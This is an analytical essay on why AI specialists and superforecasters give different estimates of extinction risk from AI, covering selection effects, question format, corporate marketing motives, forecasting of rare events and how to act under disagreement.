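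Part of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become, which technology specialists should know something about. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar division among AI researchers in general. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think it inevitable were far more likely to name hype (10% against 2%).

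People who choose to study a danger aren't necessarily biased about it. Some of them presumably changed careers because they read the arguments and found them convincing. The surveys of toxicologists also showed that studying harm doesn't always make people alarmed. But people who know more about safety research don't necessarily know more about other areas, since Field's most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others.

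To help separate the effect of knowledge from that of selection, researchers could choose AI engineers at random and pay them to spend several months on safety research. If the engineers became about as worried as safety researchers, selection could not be the main explanation. If they were no more worried than before, that would be evidence against the claim that knowledge causes the worry.

Personal acquaintance is a particularly bad guide here. Someone who knows AI researchers through a forum about AI risk, and other people through family, will find that the researchers they know worry more, even if AI researchers as a whole worry less than other people. A participant in the *Is this true?* thread raised this possibility after another reported that, in their experience, people in AI worried more.

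O'Donovan and colleagues cite work by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, which predicts that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. An AI researcher might therefore put the chance that AI systems will kill people at 10% because nobody understands the systems well, without having any specific evidence that they will. Such an estimate can still justify precautions, but an outsider who already knew that the specialists were uncertain would learn little more from it.

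### Comparisons with older technologies

Superforecasters are not the lay public, so the gap between them and AI specialists does not show that the old expert–lay gap has reversed. Specialists can be less worried than the public and more worried than superforecasters, as they were in the study of the risk of nuclear war by 2045.

If AI follows the same order, the old pattern has not reversed, and the superforecasters are a third group that earlier researchers did not survey. A study could test this by asking specialists, superforecasters and a random sample of the public for the probability of the same AI catastrophe, in a format that all three understood. If the specialists gave the highest figure, this reading would be wrong.

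A probability of extinction also differs from a rating of riskiness. An engineer might give nuclear power a low rating because it kills few people in a normal year, and still put the chance of an eventual disaster at 1%. Journalists might report that probability as a sign of alarm, even though her rating shows none. AI specialists' alarm could seem new partly because researchers now ask for probabilities.

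Estimates of small probabilities also depend on the format of the question. The public's estimate of extinction risk fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. If AI specialists' estimates fell nearly as far, their alarm would be mostly an artefact of the percentage format. If their estimates stayed at a few percent in either format, this objection would be much weaker.

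Axios compares a 10% chance of doom with a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Almost nobody would board such a plane. The analogy fairly conveys how much danger a 10% chance represents, but it works less well for the evidence behind the estimates. An aircraft engineer can draw on test flights and crash records, while an AI researcher's 10% may be a rough way of saying that nobody knows.

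### Could the warnings be marketing?

In May 2023, the heads of several AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent's *The real reason companies are warning* called it "something like a reverse marketing campaign", since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Suspicion of such warnings was even stronger in September 2026, when Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

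Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings were more useful for avoiding regulation. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes, problems that companies could already be held responsible for. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the warnings worked and kept repeating them than that they planned this in secret.

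This sequence of events shows that companies may have benefited, but not that they were insincere. The warnings can also hurt the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would harm them far more than rules about deepfakes would. And if talk of extinction reliably sold AI, the whole industry would probably use it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia have publicly dismissed the idea.

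In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says his warning "is not a marketing stunt". He adds that executives tone down their fears in public and express them more strongly in private. Statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, partly support this claim. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but in his 2023 testimony to Congress he listed privacy, disinformation and economic disruption instead. He also signed the extinction statement that same month, so his record doesn't clearly show that he either exaggerates the danger in public or plays it down.

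*If Anyone Builds It* objects that motives are irrelevant: "If discussing danger is profitable, that doesn’t affect whether the danger is real." That is correct about the danger itself, and a good reason to examine the technical arguments directly. But people who rely on the warnings as evidence have to consider motives. In the earlier example, suppose a commercial incentive raised the engineers' chance of issuing a warning to 40% if the technology were dangerous and to 20% if it were safe. Their warning would then raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to only 18%, instead of 40%.

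Warnings should be discounted most when they come from an executive before a share offering, less from an employee who gives up a job to speak, and less still from an academic with no stake in any company. If executives gave much lower risk estimates in internal messages than in public, that would support the view that their warnings are marketing. Equal or higher private estimates would count against it, as would warnings that continued after they had begun to drive customers away. So far, public evidence of what executives say in private consists mainly of accounts from people like Coxon.

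### No practice with extinction

Neither specialists nor superforecasters have had feedback on forecasts of human extinction. Even a global catastrophe as the tournament defines it may have no precedent, because the deaths must occur within five years. *The Extinction Tournament* mentions that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades.

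*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute's research director about which group to believe. Karger says there is very little research on how accurately people forecast low-probability events. If everyone is bad at telling a one-in-a-million chance from a 1% chance, both groups' estimates could be far too high, so he warns against assuming that the truth lies between them.

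His point is strongest for extremely small probabilities, since no practical number of questions could separate a one-in-a-million chance from one in a billion. But the probabilities that the tournament's groups gave for AI extinction were large enough for researchers to test forecasts of that size on other events. Suppose both groups forecast 1,000 unlikely events that could happen within a year. If specialists gave each a 3% chance, they would expect 30 to happen, while superforecasters who gave each 0.38% would expect about 4. Researchers could compare these forecasts with the actual number to see which group handles small probabilities better, although skill with ordinary rare events might not carry over to extinction.

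The tournament's short-run questions have not settled the matter. Karger's team had found few such questions on which the median forecasts of the most and least worried thirds of participants differed greatly, and he called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect a verdict after two years.

### Do superforecasters underrate the unprecedented?

Superforecasters often start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. To forecast whether a government will fall this year, for instance, they would first check how often such governments fall. For something that has never happened, this method gives a number near zero, and a cautious forecaster may not adjust it enough.

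The superforecasters' record on AI is consistent with this. They underestimated progress on mathematics and language tests by more than the specialists did. The experts forecast that the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 would cost about $65 million, and the superforecasters' forecast was lower. Karger expected both forecasts to be too low, the superforecasters' by more.

However, the superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than climate specialists about hydrogen and carbon capture. In 2026 they also gave a 70% chance to an AI-driven disaster of a kind that had never occurred, which was higher than the experts' estimate. This suggests that they can take unprecedented events seriously.

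They may instead give low figures for extinction because they believe societies respond to danger. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that sceptics generally regarded the world as more resilient, and that the two sides disagreed about how well humanity can coordinate and regulate AI. On this view, serious accidents are likely and would prompt people to prevent worse ones. A series of accidents after which governments and companies changed nothing would be strong evidence against this view.

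To test whether superforecasters underrate the chance of unprecedented events, researchers would have to collect many forecasts of such events, including those that then didn't happen. Counting only the events that happened would make any cautious forecaster seem to underrate them. If 10 of 100 such events happened, an average forecast of about 2% would show that superforecasters had underrated them, while an average of about 10% would not.

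The superforecasters in the tournament may also differ from other good forecasters. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* mentions that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave much higher estimates of AI risk. Yet three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who took part may have been more worried than average. Some specialists may have stayed away because they thought the danger too urgent to spend 50 hours on forecasts. Selection could therefore have widened or narrowed the gap.

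### When the choice of group matters

Readers may be tempted to trust whichever group agrees with them. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, admitted that she had expected to favour the superforecasters until she saw that their estimates were lower than hers.

Averaging the two groups' estimates still requires choosing which average to use, and the data provide no basis for that choice. For the risk of human extinction caused by AI, the arithmetic mean of the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1.7%, while the geometric mean is about 1.1%.

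Karger suggests checking whether a decision depends on which group one believes. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the risk of extinction is above 0.1%, it is justified on either group's estimate. If it is so expensive that it is worthwhile only above 1%, it is justified on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. The economist Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster scientific progress is worth the danger, and his results changed a great deal depending on which group he relied on.
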